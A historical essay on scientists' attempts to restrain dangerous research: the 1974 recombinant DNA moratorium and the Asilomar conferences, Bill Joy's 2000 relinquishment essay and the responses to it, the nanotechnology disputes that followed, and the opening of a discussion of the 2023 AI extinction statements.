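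Berg had a stake in the work but still gave way, though the sacrifice may have been modest. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, says that the experiment Berg really cared about was the reverse one, putting bacterial genes into SV40, and that he continued it.

### How one laboratory's problem became everyone's

In 1971 few people had the skill to make recombinant DNA. A year later Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, found that an enzyme called *Eco*RI cuts DNA so that the ends stick together. Any two pieces cut with it could be joined, whatever species they came from. Berg later said that this made the procedure easy enough for a high-school class.

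Biologists were also becoming uneasy about tumour viruses in general. Peterson (2010) points out in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that many people entering the field had trained as biochemists and had never learned to handle dangerous microbes. Andrew Lewis, a government scientist, had a hybrid of SV40 and a human respiratory virus and hesitated to send samples to laboratories without proper containment. According to Grace, Watson threatened to denounce him to his director, the journal *Science* and Congress for withholding the virus.

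In January 1973 Berg and others gathered about a hundred scientists at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss tumour viruses. Berg told them that failing at least to try to define the hazards would be "to play Russian roulette". Francis Black of Yale replied, in effect, that biologists should accept some risk if they believed in curing cancer, and that even five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the benefit. Berg also had his own staff tested for antibodies to SV40 and found that all of them had been exposed. Nobody had fallen ill, but the test results were good evidence that viruses were escaping from their dishes.

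In June 1973, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described a new experiment at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids. He and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA found in bacteria, and got bacteria to copy the combined plasmid. The plasmids carried genes for antibiotic resistance. Attendees discussed the dangers that evening. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and by a smaller majority to make the request public. The Academy set up a committee and put Berg in charge.

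By the time Berg's committee met at MIT in April 1974, his student John Morrow had worked with Boyer and Cohen to put frog DNA into bacteria. The bacteria copied the DNA and made RNA from it, which suggested that bacteria could carry genes from almost any animal. The committee quickly agreed to ask for a pause.

### What Berg's committee asked for

In a letter to *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment:

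- building plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have, or that combined resistances to medically useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature;
- linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to any other DNA that copies itself, as Berg had planned to do with SV40.

For experiments like Morrow's, which joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, the committee asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully. Animal DNA often contains sequences also found in tumour viruses, so these experiments were not obviously safer than the two deferred kinds. Baltimore later explained that the choice was tactical, because the case against these experiments was vaguer and more convoluted than the easily grasped case against the deferred ones, and a stronger demand would have made the whole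 statement harder to accept.

The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year. The signatories admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait or might never happen.

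Many of the biologists concerned had already heard about the request from a colleague. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that Daniel Nathans, one of the signatories, outlined it at a workshop in Belgium in May, and those present generally agreed with it. Baltimore did the same at Cold Spring Harbor a few days later.

### Why the moratorium held

Many scientists protested against Berg's letter, but they all observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, even though it had no legal force. The NIH's power to withhold grants, which people often credit, explains compliance with the later guidelines much better than it explains the moratorium. In 1974 the NIH had only promised to act promptly on the committee's recommendations. Some grant-holders may have inferred that their funding was at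 risk, but the NIH had not threatened anybody.

A better explanation is that the people best placed to break the moratorium had signed it. Cohen, Boyer, Davis and David Hogness were all making recombinant DNA, and all four signed the letter. By contrast, Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in 1939 but never secured his agreement. Joliot-Curie could also publish without embarrassment, because physicists normally published their results. A biologist who broke the moratorium in late 1974 would have had to publish the experiment to get any credit, and colleagues who had just read the appeal would have seen it.

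The moratorium was also easy to accept. It covered a small part of the field, so most other work with recombinant DNA could continue, and researchers could expect it to be short because the signatories had called for a meeting within months. Martin Rees, an astronomer who has written on technological risks, suspects that a voluntary agreement was easier to reach because the field was small, and that it would be much harder in a larger, more commercial field. He took no part in the events, but his explanation is plausible.

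Mertz and Baltimore both connected their concern about biohazards with the politics of the time, when students and scientists were protesting against the use of science in the Vietnam War. Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain*, a bestseller about a deadly microbe, had also frightened the public. It is hard to know how much any of this contributed to the pause, since many other kinds of research continued in the same climate.

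The Soviet Union was one large exception to the claim that everyone complied. Cobb notes that it had started a secret programme, FERMENT, to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA even before the 1975 conference. Peer pressure worked on scientists who published their results and wanted their colleagues' respect, but not on a secret military programme.

### Agreement at Asilomar

The conference that Berg's committee had called for opened at Asilomar on 24 February 1975. About 140 scientists came, more than fifty of them from outside the United States, along with lawyers and sixteen journalists. They had to decide whether to end the moratorium and, if so, on what terms.

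The biologists disagreed for most of three days. Some thought the research was very dangerous, and others saw almost no risk. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now opposed any regulation, and he called out that nobody could measure the risks. Microbiologists who worked on plasmids complained that they faced the strictest rules although they had the most experience with bacteria.

Berg believed that two things changed people's minds. One was a proposal by Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, to use bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside a laboratory. This let scientists treat safety as a technical problem, and many started suggesting solutions. The other was a session with lawyers on the last evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had written to Berg and asked to be invited, explained that scientists and their institutions could be liable if their research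 harmed someone, and that government inspectors could enter their laboratories and impose fines. Dworkin recalled that the scientists found points that were elementary to any lawyer "novel, shocking and frightening". Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who was there, was dismayed that the risk of lawsuits influenced his colleagues more than the risk of giving somebody cancer.

Fear of legislation had much the same effect. Brenner warned repeatedly that if the scientists did nothing, the public would condemn them and the government would step in. By Berg's account, almost everyone eventually agreed that it was better to design their own restrictions than to have others impose them.

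Berg also credited the journalists, who took part in the discussions on condition that they published nothing until the conference was over. He thought their presence kept it from looking like a secret meeting whose conclusions everyone else had to accept. He also thought it helped to spend much of the time on new science, because a meeting about risks alone would have bored people and many would have stayed away. These are an organiser's recollections of his own success, and the factors are difficult to separate. The evidence is strongest for the legal session, since several other participants described its effect too.

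The organisers worked through the last night on a statement. They expected to lose a vote and planned to present the text as their own, but Brenner called for a show of hands. The conference approved the statement section by section, and no more than five or six people voted against any section.

### The dissenters

Cohen voted against letting the organisers write up a consensus after the meeting, and he remembered only Watson and Joshua Lederberg voting with him. Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist, was one of the people Berg had consulted before dropping the SV40 experiment in 1971. Cohen's worry about the text had some basis, since the organisers revised it after the vote and Sinsheimer thought the final version differed from the draft in several significant respects.

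Cohen also charged, more seriously, that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so, and that the affair had become "a sort of witch hunt". Boyer called the week a nightmare. If they were right, the lopsided votes are weak evidence of what the participants really thought.

It is difficult to test how much intimidation affected the vote. The vote was public, the organisers were powerful figures in the field, and Brenner recalled that the younger scientists had been very quiet. But Boyer complained of accusations and shouting from the floor, which suggests that not everyone was afraid to speak. The organisers had also expected to be outvoted. Intimidation probably silenced some people, especially junior ones, but it seems unlikely to have produced the whole majority.

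### Matching the precautions to the risk

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the research go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. It set out four levels of containment, each adding precautions to those of the level below.

| Estimated risk | Example | Laboratory | Host bacteria |
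|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection | Existing strains |
| Low | DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays | Existing strains, until safer ones are ready |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses or from warm-blooded animals | Gloves, filters, air pressure lower than outside | Strains that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
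| High | Extra antibiotic resistance for the most virulent human pathogens | Air locks, showers, treatment of all air and waste | Rigorously tested strains that grow only in the laboratory |

A short list of experiments fell above these levels, and nobody was to perform them yet. They included working with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, working with toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

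Physical and biological barriers could partly replace each other. Work with certain harmless pieces of virus DNA, for instance, required a moderate-risk laboratory if scientists used existing bacteria, but could move to a low-risk one once weaker bacteria became available. This gave scientists a reason to develop safer bacteria. The organisers admitted that their risk estimates were partly intuition and said the categories should move up or down as evidence came in.

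The NIH's new advisory committee first met on 28 February 1975, right after the conference. That summer, 48 biologists petitioned against its draft, which they saw as substantially lowering safety standards. After more drafts and a public hearing, the NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They were legally weak, without even the status of a regulation, but institutions that broke them could lose their NIH funds. Baltimore estimated that the NIH provided more than 90 per cent of the money for research at the time. Some private funders also imposed the guidelines.

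Companies that took no federal money did not have to follow the guidelines. Berg thought these companies still followed them more strictly than universities did, because neighbours might have picketed a careless plant until it closed and because companies could afford better facilities.

Compliance was not perfect among academics, though Baltimore's later claim that everybody in industry obeyed every recommendation may be true. Yi describes how, in early 1977, a researcher racing to clone the insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February and kept working with the resulting bacteria for a time before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory, at the same university, reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

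### Did scientists narrow the agenda to keep control?

Baltimore opened the 1975 conference by ruling out discussion of two subjects, biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings. He very likely considered both important. He told the audience that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, and *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* finds that scientists and the press were already widely discussing human genetic engineering in the early 1970s.

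The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, whose history of the controversy Grace draws on heavily, argues that these limits kept decisions in scientists' hands. Most participants came from fields that stood to benefit from the research. Few came from the health sciences, and none represented environmental interests. Krimsky suggests that inviting more people from these groups would have meant "losing control of the issues", which the organisers were anxious to avoid.

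The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, the biologist whose course Mertz had taken at MIT, but left him out when he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research. A group called Science for the People sent a paper asking for a wider debate, but Brenner said that most people "just read and threw away" it. Jonathan King, a member of the group, thought that attending as the only left-winger would have been a set-up.

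The historian Susan Wright listened to the tapes of the final session and, according to Cobb, found that participants repeatedly tried to add that some experiments were too dangerous to perform under any circumstances, while Berg and Baltimore resisted. As a compromise, Berg proposed saying that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available, which left open whether they could be allowed later. The working group on plasmids had also asked for an international treaty against genetically altered weapons. Baltimore explained that the organisers had left this out because people disagreed about whether it raised a philosophical question about freedom of inquiry.

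Other critics object to treating the whole matter as one of technical risk. According to Yi, the scholar Benjamin Hurlbut is among those who think the conference left too little room for ethical, moral and social questions. The historian Charles Weiner wrote that the conference dealt with "the means, not the ends", as quoted by GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops. Inf'OGM (2025), another campaigning outlet, reports that Sinsheimer complained in 1975 that the conference ignored the possibility of large-scale engineering of plants, animals and eventually people.

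Berg and Baltimore replied that the narrow agenda made agreement possible. The participants knew something about laboratory hazards, but they had no special authority on ethics and no control over germ warfare. Baltimore thought a similar conference on embryonic stem cells would be impossible, because the questions rest on religious and social beliefs. Berg said people at several failed stem cell meetings had argued about when life begins and agreed on nothing. He added that applications such as human genetic engineering were still far off, while the risky experiments were ready to start.

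This is a good defence of the agenda as a way to get a decision in three and a half days, but not against the charge about control, which the organisers' own words support. Singer, one of the organisers, wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation". She thought laws would be too inflexible, and she may have been right, but she and her colleagues clearly wanted to keep the decisions among scientists and their funders.

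The scientists also had a financial interest that most conference participants did not know about. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the call for a moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. Berg learned of this shortly before the conference and worried that publicity would derail it. Cohen said the university had taken the initiative and that he would not profit personally. Even so, the conference would have been much harder to present as disinterested if everybody had known about the application.

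The most serious omission at Asilomar proved to be biological weapons. Baltimore raised the issue with the American arms-control agency after the conference, and in 1980 the countries that had signed the Biological Weapons Convention agreed that it covered recombinant DNA. The Soviet programme continued regardless. A paragraph on weapons from Asilomar probably would not have stopped it, but the participants were reassuring the public about accidents while the Soviet government was already working on weapons.

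### Cambridge and the loosening of the rules

People outside science got a say in the summer of 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT. Singer testified that the NIH guidelines were effective. The council nonetheless banned the research for three months, later extended the ban to six, and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

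The council had done, on a small scale, what the scientists at Asilomar feared. Members of Congress proposed national restrictions too, and one senator told his colleagues that the research was the most dangerous work ever undertaken in the country. None of the bills passed, and Berg attributed this largely to the arrival of biotechnology companies.

The feared hazards did not appear. In late 1978 the NIH began relaxing its rules for work with the DNA of higher organisms. One reason was the discovery that these organisms' genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium was unlikely to make a working product from a natural animal gene. The NIH went on to revise the guidelines nearly thirty times. In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught them. In 2004, Berg said that hundreds of millions of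 experiments had been done without a documented hazard to public health.

But the precautions were weaker than people believed. The geneticist George Church and his colleagues later found that supposedly disabled *E. coli* could survive by feeding on the remains of ordinary *E. coli*, which are plentiful in sewers and the gut. If the altered bacteria had been as dangerous as Pollack feared, the biological barrier might have failed to contain them.

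Biologists still disagree about whether they should have known in 1975 that the experiments were safe. Many of Berg's colleagues came to think so, since bacteria take up foreign DNA in nature all the time. But that had not been established by the conference, and Grace finds no strong argument for safety that the participants clearly should have seen. Experienced microbiologists had also been horrified to see biochemists pour gallons of live culture down the drain, and although the alarm was false, the guidelines forced people to learn safer habits.

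### What the fiftieth anniversary added

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar to mark the anniversary. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) describes the meeting as an attempt to correct the first one's omissions. A fifth of the attendees were younger researchers, and social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups also took part. The agenda this time included biological weapons, as well as artificial intelligence in biotechnology and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, against which people and animals might have no defence.

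The participants published 27 statements, which they called entreaties, rather than a single agreement like the one in 1975. Each statement needed the support of at least thirty participants, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Cobb attributes the lack of a single agreement to ambition, because the second conference took on the future of a whole industry, while the first had one limited aim that people could vote on. This explanation fits Berg and Baltimore's defence rather well, but the second conference was never meant to write rules, so it is not a fair test of whether a broad agenda can produce them.

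The wider guest list did not settle the complaint about who takes part, either. One of the younger participants wrote in GMWatch that most people there effectively worked in biotechnology. Cobb observes that nobody debated human genetic engineering or experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, though the organisers had wanted to discuss the virus experiments.

Historians writing for the anniversary also gave reasons to doubt that the whole profession was examining its conscience in 1975. Cobb stresses that most molecular biologists took no part and that some were not interested. Yi shows how quickly arguments about patents and competition overshadowed those about safety. Cobb concludes that people need to debate a technology before it is commercialized, because large financial interests make it very hard to restrict afterwards.

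In 1974 Berg could reach most of the people whose cooperation he needed with one letter and a few conference talks. An interviewee in Michigan Public (2025) doubted that a meeting like the one in 1975 could happen again, because the tools for altering genes have become cheap, easy to use and widely available.

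## Why did Joy's 2000 essay change so little?

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) asked the whole world to give up the most dangerous research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, without giving an end date or listing specific experiments. In 1974 Paul Berg had asked biologists only to put off two kinds of experiment for a few months. Joy's essay became one of the best known that *Wired* ever printed, and several prominent technologists replied within months, but no laboratory seems to have stopped work because of it.

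### From self-replication to relinquishment

Joy dated his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected people to merge with intelligent machines, gave him part of a forthcoming book. One passage described people leaving more and more decisions to machines, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy then discovered that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written the passage. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy still saw some merit in the reasoning, and over the next year or so he worked out his own argument.

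Joy's argument starts from self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a microbe, microscopic machine or robot that copies itself could multiply beyond anyone's control. In genetic engineering, Joy mainly feared an artificial plague. For nanotechnology, he borrowed a scenario from Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described machines that build things molecule by molecule. Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days, which nanotechnologists came to call the "gray goo" problem. In robotics, Joy expected computers to be a million times as powerful by about 2030 as they were in 2000. He thought this would make an intelligent robot possible, and soon afterwards a species of them.

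Building nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time. Joy believed that the new technologies would require only knowledge, so small groups or even individuals could cause destruction on a scale once possible only for states. Companies were also developing these technologies for sale, which made it hard to imagine confining the work to national laboratories.

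Joy's historical evidence was the atomic bomb. The physicists kept working on it after Germany's defeat had removed their original reason for building it, which Joy attributed mainly to momentum. He quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said that nobody "had the courage or the foresight to say no". Joy concluded that scientists have to think about consequences early, before a project becomes hard to stop.

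Joy settled on relinquishment after rejecting the alternatives. Moving to other planets would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow the settlers. Drexler had proposed a defensive shield of tiny machines, a kind of immune system for the planet, but Joy feared that the shield might attack the biosphere. He thought the only realistic choice left was to limit "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Enforcing this would require inspections "on an unprecedented scale", in cyberspace as well as in physical facilities, and scientists would have to adopt an ethical code and blow the whistle when necessary.

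Joy's list of alternatives left out the approach biologists took at Asilomar, which was to match the precautions to the risk. His main precedent was also weaker than he suggested. He called the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to an international ban, "a shining example of relinquishment". But the ban had not stopped the secret Soviet programme, and the treaty has never had an inspection system that Joy could have copied.

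### What Joy knew at first hand

Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, helped design three microprocessor families, and worked on the programming language Java. He had no first-hand experience of the three technologies he warned about, though robotics would depend on the kind of computing he did. He admitted that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. He relied on reading and friends for his knowledge of genetic engineering.

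Joy's views on nanotechnology had already changed twice. He read Drexler in the 1980s and spoke about ethics at a nanotechnology conference in 1989, but physicists then convinced him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 another physicist told him that electronics made from single molecules were now practical, and he became worried again.

Joy did speak from experience when he said that engineers tend to overestimate their ability to design things. He had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable, with less success than he wanted. That experience is a good reason to expect that self-replicating machines would go wrong if somebody built them, but it doesn't help much in judging whether anybody could build them by 2030. For that, Joy relied on Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the steady growth of computing power.

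### How real was the danger?

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied to Joy on 13 April 2000 in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. Brown and Duguid (2000) accused him of tunnel vision because he could see technology advancing rapidly but not the forces slowing it. They recalled that futurists in the 1950s had expected a small nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, treaties and accidents slowed nuclear power to a crawl. Genetic engineering had also looked unstoppable until about 1999, when consumers began boycotting modified foods and the seed company Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

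Both examples involve large organisations working in the open, where neighbours can protest and regulators can inspect them. Joy was at least as worried about small groups with no customers or licence to lose. Social pressure does little to restrain such groups, so this reply is more convincing for reckless companies than for terrorists.

Brown and Duguid made a better argument in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a longer version of the reply, where they pointed out that nothing replicates by itself, because every replicator depends on its surroundings. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist who had worked with Drexler, had written that artificial replicators function only in carefully controlled environments. Such a machine would probably stop working outside the laboratory. That dependence makes gray goo much less likely, but it is less reassuring about engineered microbes, whose natural relatives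 already thrive in the wild and in people. Brown and Duguid themselves described an invasive seaweed, possibly a mutant from aquariums, that was spreading along the coasts of France and California.

They were most dismissive about robots. In 2000 they thought computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language, common sense and learning ability of a five-year-old. They also reported that experts at an MIT conference on humanoid robots had rated the possibility of robots eventually displacing people at zero on a scale from zero to five.

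A more philosophical objection is that Joy adopted from Kurzweil and Moravec the undefended assumption that a person is essentially software that could run in any body. If that is false, nobody will become immortal by moving into a machine. But Joy did not want people to try this anyway, and a robot could be dangerous without being a person or conscious.

Brown and Duguid's argument from the slow progress of computer science was reasonable in 2000 but is now out of date. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, reported in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI models were starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and that some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing over almost all their programming to AI. This does not show that robots will replace people, but it removes the main reason Brown and Duguid gave for not worrying.

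Joy's early critics hardly touched the weakest point in his case, his claim that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola, even though one of its senior members had trained in virology. As Amodei explains, anyone can look up a genome, but making a weapon also takes a great deal of practical skill. In 2000, this was a strong reason to think the danger was further away than Joy feared.

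### Could anyone have carried out relinquishment?

Kurzweil accepted nearly everything Joy wrote about the danger. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) recalled that he had helped bring it to Joy's attention, and that in public debates he usually ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. He objected only to Joy's remedy, which was to abandon whole fields. He argued that nobody could halt nanotechnology because it was the result of countless separate efforts to make things smaller. Abandoning whole fields, he said, would also deprive people with cancer of future treatments and drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise.

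Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, in which engineers give up particular designs. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, had proposed a guideline against building machines that can replicate in a natural environment. Merkle's design required each machine to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, so its operators could stop the machine from multiplying. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, defensive technologies and more computer surveillance by the police.

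This is close to what biologists had done after Asilomar, and it would have given nanotechnologists something definite to do. Kurzweil admitted, though, that Merkle's design cannot work in ordinary living things, which carry their own DNA. He cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up with self-replicating threats. He estimated that the damage from these viruses was worth less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computers and networks. But people can repair a computer network after a bad attack, and an average over many small losses is little reassurance about a plague that might happen only once.

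The Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) was a much angrier reply. The philosopher Max More, who wrote it, belonged to a movement that hoped to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. He accused Joy of a "public show of ignorance" about earlier work on these risks, and in particular of giving the Foresight Institute no credit for planning against them. The charge is partly unfair, since Joy had quoted Drexler's warnings at length and mentioned the institute and its purpose. It also doesn't settle whether the danger exists, since Joy could have been right about that without knowing the earlier work.

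More's case against Joy's remedy, giving up the research, was stronger. He argued that six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies that offered them wealth, health and military power, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of even nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect. If only some countries gave up the research, they would disarm themselves and leave the technology to the least scrupulous. His conclusion that open societies should speed up follows less easily, because faster research also puts dangerous knowledge within reach of the people he feared.

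Some of the disagreement was about values, which no evidence about nanotechnology could have settled. Max More wrote that survival alone would not be enough for him, even if relinquishment made it more likely, because he cared more about knowledge and overcoming human limits. He also counted every death from old age among the harms of delay.

Joy's critics rejected his remedy but were much more receptive to his warning. Kurzweil and More agreed that self-replicating machines could be dangerous, and Brown and Duguid were grateful to him for warning of trouble when so many of his colleagues insisted there was none ahead. Calling relinquishment the only realistic alternative hurt his case, because readers who thought it hopeless could then drop the whole subject (a reaction psychologists have also studied with other frightening messages). He also never specified which technologies were "too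 dangerous", so his critics could assume he meant entire fields, and Kurzweil could say that he and Joy differed only over how narrowly to define what should be relinquished.

### An essay at the top of the market

Joy's essay appeared in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Pethokoukis points out in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later* that the technology-heavy Nasdaq share index had peaked in March and would not return to that level until 2015. Seven months before Joy's essay, the magazine's Kevin Kelly had promised its readers "you'll be a millionaire soon".

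In 2001 Joy said that the high-tech world had been occupied with stock offerings. In the essay, he had similarly complained that there was no profit in publicizing the dangers.

The technology boom can explain only a small part of why Joy's essay changed so little, though it did give people in technology a strong reason to ignore his warning in the spring of 2000. Brown, Duguid and More had all replied by early May. The boom then ended, and by early 2001 the American economy was in recession. If stock offerings had been the main obstacle, relinquishment should have found more supporters once there were few offerings left to pursue, but it did not.

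It probably mattered more that researchers had so little to relinquish. Berg could name experiments that biologists were ready to carry out, but Brown and Duguid described nanotechnology in 2000 as "almost wholly on the drawing board". Chemists who agreed with Joy's essay weren't building self-replicating machines, so they had no such work to stop.

### What happened in nanotechnology

If Joy's essay changed any field, it was most likely nanotechnology. The United States set up a large research programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, in 2000. Its leading scientific spokesman was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University. In September 2001 Smalley argued in *Scientific American* that Drexler's machines were impossible because putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers". He argued that the fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would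 be too fat to fit into the available space and too sticky to release the atoms they picked up.

Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter in April 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed a full exchange that December. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced it as a dispute over whether it is possible to build assemblers, devices that position atoms and molecules for precisely defined reactions. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins to order. Smalley replied that such machines need water and cannot make materials like steel or silicon. Drexler said his assemblers would instead hold reactive molecules and move them mechanically, without needing water.

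Smalley ended by complaining that Drexler had "scared our children". The New Atlantis (2004), a journal of technology and society, said that the two men had not addressed each other's arguments and had settled nothing, and that nobody had yet sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. The lack of a refutation did not show that an assembler would work, and nobody had built one.

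The dispute mattered for Joy's warning because gray goo requires machines of roughly the kind that Smalley called impossible. If Smalley was right, there was nothing to relinquish, and the government could keep funding nanotechnology without worrying about gray goo. Kurzweil (2003) objected in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that Smalley was denying both the promise and the peril of the technology.

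According to the Foresight Institute, Smalley attacked Drexler's ideas because he feared that Joy's essay threatened government funding. The dates fit, since Smalley's article came out about a year and a half after the essay. But the institute was defending Drexler, its founder, and guessing at an opponent's motives, and Smalley may simply have thought the chemistry was wrong.

American legislators took the societal questions more seriously than Smalley did. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President Bush signed in December 2003, required the government to consider ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns as the technology developed. It also required a study of whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines, in areas including self-replicating machines, their release into the environment, defensive technologies and artificial intelligence.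 The same law authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years.

In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a report for the government in July 2004. They saw no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. They were much more concerned about nanoparticles, extremely small particles already in use that might be toxic. They recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, and that people avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible until scientists knew more.

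Joy probably deserves some credit for the American study. Its topics are very close to those in his essay, which had made politicians aware of self-replicating machines. But Drexler had been warning about them since 1986, and the Foresight Institute had also proposed guidelines. The British recommendations on nanoparticles owe much less to Joy, because he had not written about toxic dust. The law was not a step towards giving up the field, since it spends billions on expanding it.

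Pethokoukis suggests that Joy may have had a much larger effect. He observes that the National Nanotechnology Initiative never pursued Drexler's machines, despite early hype, and thinks fears like Joy's are a possible reason. If so, Joy got much of what he wanted in one of his three fields, partly through officials who denied that the danger existed. The evidence for this is thin. President Clinton had announced the initiative in January 2000, before the essay came out, and the doubts of chemists like Smalley could explain the choice of projects on their own. Pethokoukis also has a general thesis to support, that gloomy visions of the future hold back progress.

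On the four-level scale, the essay clearly got attention, and its account of the danger won some endorsement from peers. Institutional action followed in nanotechnology, but it produced studies and research money, not the relinquishment Joy had called for, so his central proposal counts as dismissed. He did get the smaller thing he asked for at the end of the essay, where he wrote that his immediate hope was to take part in "a much larger discussion".

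### Rereading Joy after the advances in AI

Recent readers disagree about whether Joy was right, which is a separate question. Pethokoukis thinks the essay was not prescient. Joy expected the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible within twenty years, but Pethokoukis notes that they are still science fiction and that gene editing has so far been more promising than frightening.

Amodei judges Joy more kindly. According to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026), Amodei published his own essay on the risks of AI on 26 January 2026. He used a phrase of Joy's as the title of the section on terrorism and other destructive misuse, and quoted him at length. He read Joy's essay when it first appeared and writes that it had "a profound impact" on him. He finds the issues it raised "surprisingly prescient", but he considers it too pessimistic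 and does not want anyone to give up whole areas of technology.

Amodei corrects the weakest part of Joy's argument, the claim that knowledge alone is enough to kill on a huge scale. He argues that it also takes motive, and that ability and motive seldom go together. Somebody skilled enough to make a plague has usually spent years in training and has a career to lose. But an AI system could give an angry person of average ability the skill they lack, by guiding them through the whole process over weeks or months and correcting their mistakes. He reports that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that AI models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

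Amodei also gives what he considers the best objection, which applies equally to Joy. Few people want to commit such an attack, and those who do may lack the patience for months of work or may not want to infect themselves. Amodei thinks this is too flimsy a protection to rely on. No such attack has happened, so the most anyone can claim for Joy is that the danger looks more plausible now than it did in 2000. If one does happen, the attacker may have learned how from an intelligent machine, a possibility Joy did not consider. He expected such machines to threaten people as rivals.

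The remedies have changed more than the warning. Anthropic runs filters that detect and block answers about biological weapons, adding nearly five per cent to the cost of running some models. Amodei also supports laws that would make companies disclose more about risks, and compulsory checks on synthetic DNA orders. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus. Kahn recommended Amodei's essay more for such remedies than for its warnings.

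Amodei makes much the same case against stopping AI altogether that Kurzweil and More made against relinquishment. He argues that if one company stopped, others would carry on nearly as fast, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue. He has an interest in this conclusion because he heads a company that would have to stop. Joy's essay may have made him more careful about how people could misuse his company's models, but it did not dissuade him from building them.

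## What did the 2023 statements on AI extinction achieve?

In May 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it too, and all three companies went on building more powerful models. Two months earlier, a longer letter had called on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and none did.

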